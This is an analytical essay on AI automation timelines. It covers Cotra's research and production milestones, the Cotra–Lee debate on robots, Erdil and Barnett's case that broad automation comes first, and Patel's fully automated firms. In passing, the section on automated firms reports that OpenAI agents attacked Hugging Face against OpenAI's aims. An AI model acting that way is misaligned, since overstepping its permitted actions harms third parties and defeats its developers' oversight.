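In farming, the answer has always been 100 percent. A modern farm has seed drills and combine harvesters, but without people they would stand idle, and we would starve as surely as our ancestors would have in the year 1000. Cotra defines three points between this situation and one in which people are of no use:

1. At adequacy, output no longer falls to zero when the humans leave. The machines produce something by themselves, however slowly.
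2. At parity, removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the humans.
3. At supremacy, removing the humans would increase output.

Farming has not reached adequacy, even though giving up its machines would probably reduce the harvest by well over 90 percent. The loss from removing the machines and the loss from removing the farmers can add up to more than 100 percent because each depends on the other. Chess is past supremacy, since a person who teams up with a chess program can at best agree with all its moves, and supporting that person costs money.

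Parity is a weaker condition than it sounds. A laboratory could reach it and still slow to half its pace without its human researchers, as long as losing the AIs would slow it even more. But parity implies adequacy, because the AIs cannot matter more than the people if research stops without the people.

Early in 2026, Cotra thought that AI research was close to adequacy but had not reached it. She expected that if agents replaced all the researchers, the agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She was not certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code for years might advance the field a little. Nobody is likely to notice when AI research reaches adequacy, since no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

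METR's later assessment of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how far the company is from parity. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the gain, removing the AI would reduce the pace from 2 times its earlier level to 1.2 times, a loss of 40 percent. The real loss would be somewhat larger, because AI was already helping during the earlier period. Anthropic would be at parity only if losing all its researchers slowed it by less than that, which is hard to believe when people still set its goals.

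Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration". Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes that threshold as making two years of progress in one. The threshold concerns only speed, so a laboratory could cross it well before parity.

### From research to production

Cotra applies the three thresholds to two fields that she expects to set the pace for all others. One is AI research. The other is AI production, the chain of mines, power plants, chip factories and equipment makers that produces AI systems and keeps them running. That gives six milestones, for which she offered these rough timings in 2026:

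| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within the next couple of years | After research supremacy |
| Parity | Another couple of years later (median early 2030) | Median mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within another year | After production parity |

The two medians come from Greenblatt, who compared them with his own. His own medians were early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also includes everything needed to win a war.

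Cotra's medians are about two and a half years apart, but Greenblatt thinks subtracting medians overstates the interval between milestones like these, because any step could be very slow. His own median dates for research parity and top-expert-dominating AI are about three and a half years apart, but if research parity arrives before 2035, he expects top-expert-dominating AI only about 1.75 years later. He would expect an even shorter gap if research parity came as early as 2028, because whatever made AI advance quickly before then would probably continue.

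In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of that year in Planned Obsolescence. She gave a 10 percent chance to nearly full automation of AI research and a 2.5 percent chance to self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could maintain itself and keep growing if all humans died. The second could hardly happen without the first, so her forecasts imply that if AI research were nearly fully automated during 2026, there was about a one in four chance that self-sufficient AI would follow by the end of the year. She mainly envisaged vastly more capable AIs reorganising industrial production around the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots that companies were then making in a year, or around other existing machines.

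### Why the definition allows a 25 percent slowdown

For her January forecasts, Cotra counted AI research as fully automated if firing all the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25 percent. With a 25 percent slowdown, a year's progress would take 16 months. She pictured people still setting broad goals, such as finding a training method that needs less data, while thousands of agents designed and ran the experiments.

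Allowing some loss makes sense because people may remain slightly better at a few tasks long after a laboratory could manage without them. If the definition allowed no loss, one researcher who was unusually good at spotting faulty data could postpone the milestone. Cotra calls the 25 percent figure arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity.

She warns that changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Greenblatt's forecasts depend less on the definition. He gave research parity a 30 percent chance by the end of 2028, and gave a 26 percent chance to a stricter milestone, at which firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5 percent. The difference is small because he expects AI to advance quickly after parity.

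The choice matters more for the length of the interval. On Cotra's dates, production parity comes about two and a half years after research parity but could come only a year and a half after research supremacy.

### Why Cotra expects production to follow quickly

Cotra expects research parity to give AI companies the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. She expects the resulting AIs to need orders of magnitude less data than present systems to learn a new skill. They could then learn to operate robots, mine ore, wire a power station or make chips. The remaining work would mostly be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. This is a large assumption, given that Cotra herself, in *Self-sufficient AI*, listed learning on the job among the abilities in which agents still lagged behind people.

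Cotra's case rests only partly on that leap, because companies are already automating physical work while laboratories automate research. In her debate with Lee, she said that AI companies' orders are straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes their most advanced chips, and that it is not expanding fast enough. An AI that could do a skilled job in a chip factory would be worth a lot of money, so she expects companies to train AI for these jobs directly.

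That leaves thousands of less profitable tasks in mines, warehouses and repair shops. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of them, as general-purpose AI did with mental work. Programmers first wrote separate programs for arithmetic and for chess. Later, AI learned to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time, because developers trained it on a very wide range of material. In this analogy, factory robots and self-driving cars are like the early, specialised programs.

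Cotra also doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry's adoption of capable systems by more than a couple of years. Companies in the industry are keen on new technology, sell mostly to other businesses and face less regulation than, say, hospitals. If a supplier automated too slowly, an AI company could take over its work. This argument is more persuasive for a chip designer than for a copper mine, which an AI company would have to buy and learn to run.

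### Lee's doubts about robots

Lee has written that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. His doubts are about the robot bodies it would need, and they come from years of reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots.

The human hand has many touch sensors and can control its force precisely. Robots can dance, which is mostly a matter of physics, but have trouble picking up an object without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they have no such data for an AI to learn from. But robots might manage with different senses, as self-driving cars use laser ranging to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

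Cotra thinks robots are limited mainly by their software, as self-driving cars were. If she is right, a software update could make existing robots far more useful overnight. In Lee's view, companies would first have to design better hands and then replace the old robots.

Lee considers running costs at least as serious. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, work for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal from small injuries. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins have limited their spread, since the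 hardware needed no breakthrough.

For most jobs, a simpler machine is also cheaper than a humanoid robot. A robot arm bolted to the floor can do 90 percent of a task if a person sets the box of parts beside it. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs this way and keep a person to do the rest.

The remaining work would be spread around the world. If AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1 percent of the work that machines cannot do. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables. One person cannot do the last 1 percent of a hundred jobs if the jobs are in a hundred places, so the number of workers would fall more slowly than the amount of work left for people.

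### The knowledge inside chip factories

Lee also bases an objection on tacit knowledge, which people have from experience and have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

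Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because replacing the workers who have it is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first reply fits the way factories would automate. AI systems would work beside the Taiwanese engineers for years before replacing them, and could record every setting and its result, whereas in Lee's thought experiment nobody has time to teach a successor.

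Lee also questioned how profitable it would be to automate chip factories. He said that their routine tasks are probably automated already and that the remaining workers are there to fix things. Replacing them would save their salaries but might not produce chips much faster. Collier answered that the United States has too few people with the right training to staff new factories. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the shortage of trained staff was itself a problem of tacit knowledge. If so, the most valuable work to automate would also be the hardest to teach to an AI.

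Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that the number of machines that print chips is growing by only about 20 percent a year despite the AI boom, a rate at which it takes almost four years to double. Money alone has not made this number grow quickly, which supports Lee's view of physical industry. But the world's available computing power has tripled every year, so companies have found other ways to expand. This suggests that one slow component doesn't necessarily limit everything else.

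### Ten years or fifty

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, wrote that an AI population able to survive without people was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. She defined survival as repairing its power plants, making new chips and finding new raw materials when the old ones ran out. Lee put the chance of such a population within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen. If AI gained the necessary mental abilities within ten years, his median would leave another four decades for the remaining requirements.

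Cotra's dates are not fully consistent. In the debate she gave a 50 percent chance within ten years, which would put her median around 2036. But her median for production parity was mid-2032, and a production chain at parity can already do more than just manage without people. She may have changed her mind between the two forecasts or used the round number loosely. By February she had already found her January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Faster progress in software would bring research parity forward but might not improve robots' dexterity, in which case the interval would grow.

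Cotra's forecast also includes a route that hardly uses robots. A superintelligence might direct laboratory research that leads to microscopic, partly biological, self-copying machines. She thought it hard to show that this was very unlikely. Lee conceded that enough intelligent AIs would probably find some way to do it, but thought it might take them decades to develop such a different technology.

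They agreed much more about an arrangement in which people wear cameras and earpieces while an AI makes all the decisions and tells them exactly what to do. Lee thought this would be possible in principle a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hoped nobody would put up with it. The workers would need little training, so an AI could run such a society long before anyone built a good enough robotic hand.

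Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people it would take. She suggested that thousands might be enough if millions of robots did the rest, while he thought the number would be far higher, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems also takes tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole production chain, count the people in it and track how the number changes.

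### How many robots ten years could bring

The dispute over robots depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose that companies make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, and that no robot ever wears out:

| Total ever made | When production reaches it |
|---|---|
| 10 million | Year 10 |
| 100 million | Year 14 |
| 1 billion | Year 17 |

Lee expects that going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots will take 10 to 20 years. Doubling output every year would take about as long, so his forecast for this stage is not especially pessimistic. His overall timeline is longer than Cotra's mainly because he thinks a good prototype does not exist yet. If present designs were good enough, ten years of doubling would produce the millions of robots Cotra speaks of. To make 100 million in ten years, companies would have to increase output about 2.6-fold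 every year.

The need for repairs could greatly change the result. Factories would make about 5 million robots in the tenth year, but if each one lasted only a week, fewer than 100,000 would be working at any time. Better elbow motors might therefore increase the number of working robots more than new factories would.

Epoch AI gives reasons to doubt that the present growth in robot production will last. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers want humanoid robots for research or marketing, because the robots cannot yet do much useful work, so current sales are little evidence of demand from a bakery or a mine. But humanoid robots are growing faster than many products did at a similar stage, and manufacturers have not yet invested much in automated production lines. Epoch AI thinks such investment could sustain the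 growth if the robots become more useful.

Growth could speed up further if robots built the factories that make more robots. If a robot and its share of the machinery could make a copy of both in three months, the number of robots would grow 16-fold in a year. But this can start only when robots can do nearly all the work in their own factories and at their suppliers. Such growth would shorten the 10 to 20 years that Lee allows after a good prototype, but not the time it takes to develop the prototype.

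Cotra and Lee largely agree on what would change their minds. Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how good their hands are. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair, because cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs if people fitted machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but few of the robots were humanoid, he would conclude that people were keeping an essential role. Cotra would be less troubled by a low share of humanoids, as long as machines of some kind were taking over more of the production chain.

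### Which organisations have to wait for robots

An organisation without human workers can still buy from organisations full of them, so it does not depend on self-sufficient AI.

A software company with no office has no physical work of its own, because it rents its computing from a data centre that other people maintain. Its work is writing code, answering customers and paying bills, so automating it would require neither dexterous robots nor automated mines. If an automated researcher's skills carry over to sales and support, AI could do all of the company's work at around the time of research parity or supremacy, though laws and owners might delay the handover.

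A company that makes bathroom taps has people who load the castings, clear jams and change worn tools. AI could take over its orders, accounts and schedules as early as the software company's, but someone would still have to free a tap stuck in the polishing machine. If Lee is right about the last few percent of physical work, the factory could still need two or three people on each shift for decades. The owner could hire a repair firm to do their work and claim to have no human workers, but the factory would depend on people as much as before.

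Even so, the first tap factory without people should come well before self-sufficient AI. Its owner can choose a product that suits robots, buy castings from a foundry with human workers and learn the quirks of just one building. AI production reaches adequacy only when every essential part of the supply chain can run without people, including the parts that nobody has found worth automating. Cotra's and Lee's dates are therefore too late for the first automated manufacturers. They may be too early for organisations like nursing homes, since AI can survive without them and residents may want a person to help them out of bed.

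## The argument that broad automation comes before automated research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs, across many industries, before it can do everything researchers do. Cotra's milestones and the AI Futures Model have roughly the reverse order, with AI research automated first and most other work later.

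The argument has four premises: research explains only a small part of past growth, ordinary labour is a far bigger market than research, a researcher's job includes many things that are hard for AI, and AI progress needs chips and data as well as ideas. Only the last two bear directly on which kind of automation comes first, since the first two concern how much AI would be worth in each use.

### Research and past growth

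Labour productivity, the output of an hour's work, grew by about 1.9 percent a year in the United States between 1988 and 2022. Epoch AI's essay divides that growth roughly as follows:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More and better equipment per worker | About 0.95 | 50% |
| Research by private companies | 0.2 | 10% |
| Publicly funded research | 0.2 | 10% |
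| Better management, learning on the job, the spread of know-how and so on | 0.4 | 20% |

The figure for private research comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The one for public research comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), who credit it with a quarter of the growth that extra labour and equipment cannot explain. Together, the two kinds of research account for about a fifth of the total. (The rows leave about a tenth of it unassigned.)

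Erdil and Barnett check this against US spending. Capital investment is about $5 trillion a year and private research about $1 trillion, the same five-to-one ratio as in the table. They doubt that research is the main source of growth, even if companies spend too little on it because others get most of the benefit.

Research and equipment are harder to separate than the table suggests. When a hospital buys its first MRI scanner, the accounts record more equipment, but someone had to invent the scanner first. The figures also come from a world where researchers were scarce and took decades to train. They are good evidence that formal research has directly caused less growth than many people assume, but weak evidence about what millions of artificial researchers would do.

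### The market for ordinary labour

Americans spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so Erdil and Barnett expect AI companies to earn most of their money from ordinary work. They compare the two using elasticities, the percentage rise in output when an input rises by 1 percent. The elasticity is about 0.6 for labour and, on their estimate, about a fifth of that for research. Doubling all labour would raise output by about 52 percent, and doubling research would raise it by about 9 percent. Even if research caused all the growth that did not come from added labour and equipment, as Bloom and colleagues assumed in 2020, its elasticity would be about 0.3, and doubling it would raise output by 23 percent.

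While AI is scarce, however, the same figures imply that a dollar's worth of extra work adds roughly four times as much to output in research as elsewhere, because labour in general has five times the effect of research labour but costs 20 times as much. This overstates the advantage of research, which also needs equipment and may take years to raise output. The company that does the research may also not be the one that profits from it. An AI company would earn more by selling bookkeeping to a million shops than by making a discovery that its competitors can copy.

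That is a good reason for it to neglect cancer research, but not research on its own AI, where it keeps much more of the benefit. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argued that spending money on automating a narrow task leaves less for building 100,000 artificial researchers, who could automate 100,000 tasks.

### What researchers do all day

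To show that research takes more than abstract reasoning, Erdil and Barnett reviewed 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in O*NET, a database that breaks American occupations into tasks. They judged that reasoning alone would be enough for only six, such as writing grant applications. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work required a physical presence or complex computer use.

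This argument is convincing for medicine, where research includes tasks such as preparing tissue samples, but AI research doesn't involve those tasks. Epoch AI (2026) itself says that O*NET's tasks are too coarse to track the automation of AI research, even in the occupations closest to it.

For AI laboratories, the argument has to rest on work at a computer. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) argues that real workplaces are messy, so automating AI research should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. A researcher at Epoch AI found a small example when he tested AI on a task from his own job, moving an article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack. The AI mishandled the footnotes. He gave a 10 percent chance that AI would manage the whole publishing task by the end of 2026, even slowly, and a 50 percent chance by mid-2028.

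In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a 2025 podcast conversation, Erdil and Barnett explain why such chores might be harder for AI than mathematics. Evolution has had a long time to refine the skills that nearly everyone has, such as handling objects or changing a plan when something goes wrong. It has not refined skill at chess, which is why people differ so much at it and why computers overtook them. By this logic, AI might acquire a brilliant researcher's talent fairly early and still lack the ordinary competence to see a project through. Most other jobs need that competence too, so an AI that had it could also do them.

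Erdil and Barnett made a similar point about programming after founding Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) predicts that AI may start automating programming before most other white-collar jobs but finish after most of them. It notes that compilers already write nearly all machine code, and that programmers moved on to other work. The remaining work is hard for a computer to grade, such as making a program easy to maintain in five years or giving a customer what he wanted when his request was vague.

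Greenblatt, who expects research to be automated first, largely agrees about the breadth of skill that a superhuman AI researcher would need. But a laboratory does not need AI to do every part of a researcher's job. It can leave the footnotes to a person, or omit them, without slowing its research. The argument that broad automation comes first holds only if the tasks that AI cannot do are ones that limit the speed of research.

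### Chips and data

Erdil and Barnett think the software feedback loop would be about as likely as not to keep accelerating if it needed only researchers' effort, but they doubt that effort is enough. The compute for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that software progress depends on compute. To estimate how well extra researchers can make up for missing compute, they use an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of American manufacturing.

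If researchers and compute matter equally at the start, that value implies that even an unlimited number of researchers could make research only about five times as fast on a fixed stock of chips. The feedback loop would soon fizzle out, as Epoch AI's essay says. Still, doing five years of research in one might bring the second stage much closer. The authors admit that their evidence is low-quality, and an estimate from factories may be too high or too low for laboratories.

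Erdil and colleagues argue that once compute runs short, the laboratories need more chips, and AI can help with that only if it is used throughout the chip industry and its suppliers. They argue that AI also needs data about real work. They compare the current shortage of this data to training GPT-4 on all the text that existed in 1980, which would not have been enough regardless of the number of chips.

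Both shortages can be overcome without automating the economy first. Investors can pay for chips years before AI earns the money back. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) describes a year in which chip sales rose sharply while people still did most of the world's work. As for data, Mechanize sells simulated workplaces to AI laboratories so that their models can practise and be graded. If the simulations are realistic enough, a model can learn an office job before any office uses the model.

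### Why research could still come first

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons to expect AI research to be automated early, even among jobs that need no robots. AI researchers have very high salaries, so replacing them is worthwhile even if AI is expensive to run. Few regulations require a human to do the work. Occasional brilliance is also valuable in research, where nine bad ideas and one excellent one make a good month, while a similar record would be catastrophic for a surgeon.

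Erdil's own view that AI workers will be costly at first strengthens the point about salaries. He observes that computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than 10 times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research does. If the first capable AI workers are slow and scarce, companies will use them where people cost most. The point about brilliance is weaker, because testing the nine bad ideas uses compute.

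Laboratories also understand their own staff's jobs best, according to a dinner remark that prompted Second Thoughts' *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…*. A laboratory has years of its own code and discussions to train on, but to automate a freight company, it would have to get the records from someone else and work out what they mean.

The forum reply adds that governments may care more about AI, chip design and weapons than about consumer goods, and may direct AI to those fields first. That would require much more state control over AI than companies have so far accepted.

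### Being larger and coming earlier

Some of the dispute is about how much value each kind of automation would add, which does not determine which comes first. Barnett explained in the LessWrong discussion that by "less value" he meant that automating research alone would raise output by significantly less than automating labour broadly. That could be true even if research were automated ten years earlier. A supermarket chain spends far more on its checkout staff than on the few people who set its prices, but it may still automate pricing first because the data is already available and the work isn't physical.

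A small sector can still have large effects. AI research employs few people, but an improvement to a model can reach every company that uses it. Erdil and Barnett would reply that the model still needs chips to run on and someone to install it. A sector's size affects the order of automation mainly through incentives, because companies work hardest on whatever will make them money, and AI research is unusually profitable for laboratories.

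### What the reverse order would do to the interval

If Erdil and Barnett are right, the interval could be negative for much routine work. A broadband company might replace nearly all its helpline staff while the laboratories still needed their researchers. Automating a whole organisation is harder because it includes directing the company. Erdil and colleagues suggest that engineers who lose their programming work could move into product management or executive leadership, which they consider significantly harder to automate. Their view implies that AI might take over the helpline well before research, but executive leadership at about the same time as research or later. That puts the interval near zero for a typical organisation, and below zero only for those that need little direction.

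Both stages would also come later, because automated research would not arrive early and speed up progress. Erdil gave only about a 10 percent chance that, within ten years, AI algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

People outside the laboratories would get more warning if broad automation came first. Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of disruptive automation, over years or decades, before AI transforms science or growth, and they expect public opinion to change as this happens. If research were automated first, voters might see little change in their own jobs until AI was already improving itself.

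### The dates Erdil and Barnett give

Neither man dates automated AI research separately. Their published medians from 2025 are for remote work and economic growth:

| Forecaster | Event | Years from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | AI has automated all remote work | About 20 |
| Erdil | AI could do any job that can be done remotely | About 30 |
| Erdil | Growth above 5% a year for a couple of years | About 35 |
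| Barnett | Growth above 5% a year for a couple of years | 10 to 15 |
| Barnett | Growth above 30% a year | About 20 or slightly more |

Erdil's two forecasts for remote work conflict, because one says AI will do all remote work in 20 years and the other says it will only become able to in 30. He gave the 30-year forecast in conversation. The 20-year forecast probably deserves more weight, because he made it in writing and argued for it.

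That argument starts from wages. Jobs that people could do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, and Erdil puts the world total at roughly $20 trillion. He calculated that the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach that amount in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same rate. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so he estimated about 20 years, with a 30 percent chance that all remote work would be automated within ten.

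Nvidia's growth was already slowing when Erdil wrote, but it later picked up. Its quarterly revenue rose 106 percent in the year to July 2026, to $96.2 billion. If revenue kept doubling every year, it would reach $20 trillion a year in the spring of 2032, about the date Erdil calculated assuming no slowdown. This is a reason to expect an earlier date than he gave, but Nvidia's revenue measures what companies pay for chips, which may be far more than AI's work turns out to be worth.

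### What happened in 2025 and 2026

AI research has sped up sooner than predicted by some forecasters who expect automated research to come before broad automation. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated that AI would need about four more years to do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability, and suggested that research might start to accelerate substantially around then. By October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had already doubled, mostly because of AI.

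Meanwhile, ordinary jobs have not disappeared in large numbers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes an essay in which Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor examined software engineering, a field with few regulatory barriers. AI had not caused mass layoffs even there, and they expected most other professions to be better protected. The remaining work was deciding what to build, checking and taking responsibility for it, and understanding the business well enough to do these things.

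These findings count against the idea that ordinary work is already well ahead, but they fit what Erdil and his co-authors predicted about programming, where AI writes most of the code and people still have jobs. Another result supports their view more clearly. A critic of AI 2027 pointed out on Second Thoughts that, by its authors' own estimate, AI was speeding up its own development by only 17 percent as much as AI 2027 had predicted for that point. One of its authors replied that this was mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up was in April 2025, when the story begins.

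Forecasters on both sides have moved their dates earlier, but they still disagree about whether broad automation or automated research will come first. Erdil's median forecast for AI that could do any remote job was 40 years away in November 2023 and 30 years away in 2025. He had underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow, and he considers that growth more informative than their models' scores in mathematics. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt moved their dates for automated coding and research earlier because of AI's abilities with software.

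If AI took over an entire ordinary occupation, such as handling insurance claims, while AI companies were still recruiting researchers, that would be evidence for Erdil and Barnett's view. If the companies stopped needing researchers first, Erdil and Barnett would be wrong. In May 2026, Mechanize said its current focus was automating software engineering, and it was hiring software engineers to work on this.

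## The proposal for firms without human workers

Erdil and Besiroglu, two of Mechanize's founders, also helped the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel develop the best-known description of a company with no human workers. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) assumes that AI can already do basically anything a person can. He argues that companies of such AIs would outgrow human ones even if no single AI were cleverer than a good employee, because digital workers are much easier to organise. He was "25% sure" that he had described roughly how these firms would work.

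He gives no dates, and someone who accepts his picture can still think it is decades away, as Erdil did in 2025. The essay matters for the interval because it implies that companies would adopt full automation soon after it became possible. If automated firms are as superior as he thinks, competition would force other companies to imitate them or close.

### Copying workers and whole firms

A company that wants another good engineering team has to find and hire people, then wait while they learn how the company works. An AI has to learn this only once. Suppose training an AI to the standard of the company's best engineer costs $10 million and running each copy costs $20,000 a year, while a human engineer costs $50,000 to hire and train, plus $200,000 a year in wages.

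| Cost in the first year | Human teams of ten | AI teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| First team | $2.5 million | $10.2 million |
| Each further team | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 100 teams in total | $250 million | $30 million |

With five or more teams, the AI teams are cheaper in total, but the advantage depends on the price of computing. If ten copies cost $2.4 million a year to run, the company would need 100 teams to recover the cost of training in the first year. Copies also share their faults, so if an AI engineer misreads a safety standard, a thousand copies of it could repeat the mistake on a thousand bridges.

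The second mechanism is merging, in which copies pool what they learn. If a copy that sells roof tiles in Leeds discovers that a builder always pays late, every other copy could know it by the next morning. Patel suggests that copies could exchange written summaries, share their internal representations directly, or have new knowledge built into the model itself. Summaries are the easiest option, but they leave out whatever nobody thought to write down. Some firms could not allow free sharing. At a law firm, for example, the copy that acts for a buyer must not reveal the buyer's secrets to the copy that acts for the seller.

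The combination of merging and copying would change the chief executive's job. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, sees reports that other people have filtered, and he cannot personally supervise all of its roughly 200,000 employees. An AI version of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, review every piece of code and handle every negotiation. It would learn from all of this work. By the essay's estimate, Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for this one role, because a single good decision could be worth billions.

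Patel thinks this would also end the conflict between a company's aims and those of its employees, but that holds only if the AI shares the company's aims. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did not share OpenAI's aims. A company run by copies of one mind would also have nobody with different motives to object.

The last mechanism is copying whole firms. The essay quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who wondered why excellent corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market. His answer was that they consist of people, who cannot be copied. An automated plumbing wholesaler in Ohio could open identical branches in 50 cities, close the ones that lost money and copy the most successful one again. If this were repeated many times, firms would evolve much as living things do.

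This process would be slower than the copying itself, since a firm might duplicate itself in an afternoon and still need a year to find out whether the new branch makes a profit. Patel accepts that the market must remain as an outside check, because a very large firm can plan efficiently for something its customers don't want. He also expects a new difficulty for shareholders, because their chief executive would know nearly everything while they would know as little as they do now.

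### What Altman said while OpenAI was selling agents

In February 2026, Altman told Forbes that he ultimately wants to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI, but he gave no date. "I would never stand in the way of that," he said (Agarwal, 2026, *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*). He reasoned that a company trying to build AI that can run companies should not make an exception of itself.

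That same week, he spoke at an AI summit held by the network equipment maker Cisco. The French trade site LeBigData reported that he described companies made up entirely of AI agents that plan, coordinate and carry out the work. He thought the main obstacles were no longer technical. Companies built their security and access systems for people who log in to do one thing at a time, so these systems are very poorly suited to agents that are always active.

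The article concluded that, according to OpenAI, such a company is already possible, but nothing it quotes from Altman goes that far. The only statement it quotes in full is "People will manage teams of agents to do very complex things." Altman wrote this in a post on 5 February announcing Frontier, OpenAI's new platform for companies to create and manage agents.

It is hard to tell forecast from sales pitch in OpenAI's launch of Frontier. In Exame's *OpenAI lança Frontier, aposta para colocar agentes de IA no universo corporativo* (2026), Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the models were already intelligent enough to do the work but that companies were not yet using this ability. Frontier, the product she was selling, was meant to close that gap. OpenAI also told customers that agents free up employees' time and do not replace them, a message that is easier to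 sell to managers than the idea of a company without managers.

Altman's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to give most weight to his testable predictions. His answer to Cowen about one division of OpenAI is more useful than his prediction of an AI successor, which had no date, because he gave Cowen both an amount of work and a rough date.

He has also argued against complete automation. In a statement with Pachocki, covered in TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, he set out goals for AI that people would use. Those goals describe what OpenAI wants, so they do not contradict a forecast of what competition might cause.

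### AI beneath, beside and between people

Two of OpenAI's own employees expect a long period in which companies contain both people and AI. Asirvatham and Mokski, in *The future of the firm* (October 2026), write in their own names and state that the views are not OpenAI's. They offer no new data. A detailed Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *AI는 조직도의 아래, 옆, 사이 중 어디로 들어올까* (2026), sets out their three scenarios:

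- AI enters beneath people. An accountant called Jace stops filling in spreadsheets and manages agents that do it, so his work resembles his boss's job of a few years ago.
- AI enters beside people. A vice-president at a furniture company gives a whole team's work to AI, which reports to her just as her human teams do.
- AI enters between people. A chief executive uses AI to gather information from the engineers and pass decisions down, and so relies less on human managers.

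The last arrangement resembles Patel's all-seeing chief executive, except that people remain at the top and the bottom. Asirvatham and Mokski expect it to centralise decisions. They expect parts of all three scenarios to come true, with many more small firms and some gigantic AI holding companies.

In the first scenario, nobody has to lose their job. If AI does 90 percent of Jace's work, he could pursue goals ten times as large. PyTorchKR reports two conditions for this scenario: people must still contribute to production, and customers must want ten times as much output. The second condition is doubtful for accounting, since few companies would want ten sets of accounts, though some might want to know their costs every day.

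The proposal's most useful idea for estimating the length of the interval is that AI with a broader range of abilities is harder to build but easier to adopt. If AI can only draft invoices, someone who knows the job has to fit it into the day's work. If it can run the whole accounts department, an executive can bring it in much as she would hire a firm of accountants, and it can learn the company's habits for itself. Adoption might therefore be slow until AI is fully capable, and then speed up. Today's slow adoption would then be a poor guide to how long companies will take to use an AI that can do everything.

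### Who must sit on the board

Company law generally allows a business to have no employees, but not to have no people in charge. The rules in four major jurisdictions are:

| Jurisdiction | Who can be a director |
|---|---|
| Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies | Only human beings |
| United Kingdom | At least one human being; other directors can be companies |
| Germany | Only human beings with full legal capacity, for the management of both public and private limited companies |
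| Japan | Only human beings, for stock companies |

An AI is neither a human being nor a company, so it cannot serve as a director under any of these rules. A British company could still have one human director and leave everything else to AI. But the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, and a director who approved thousands of decisions without reading them would risk breaching both duties. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on staff and outside experts, but it is unclear whether a court would extend that protection to advice from software.

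A company could pay someone to take this risk. If its AI made 50,000 decisions a day and the director reviewed 50, the AI would be directing the company in practice, and the director would mostly be there to bear legal liability. Such a firm would come close to full organisational automation without any change in the law, though its insurer might still demand more human supervision.

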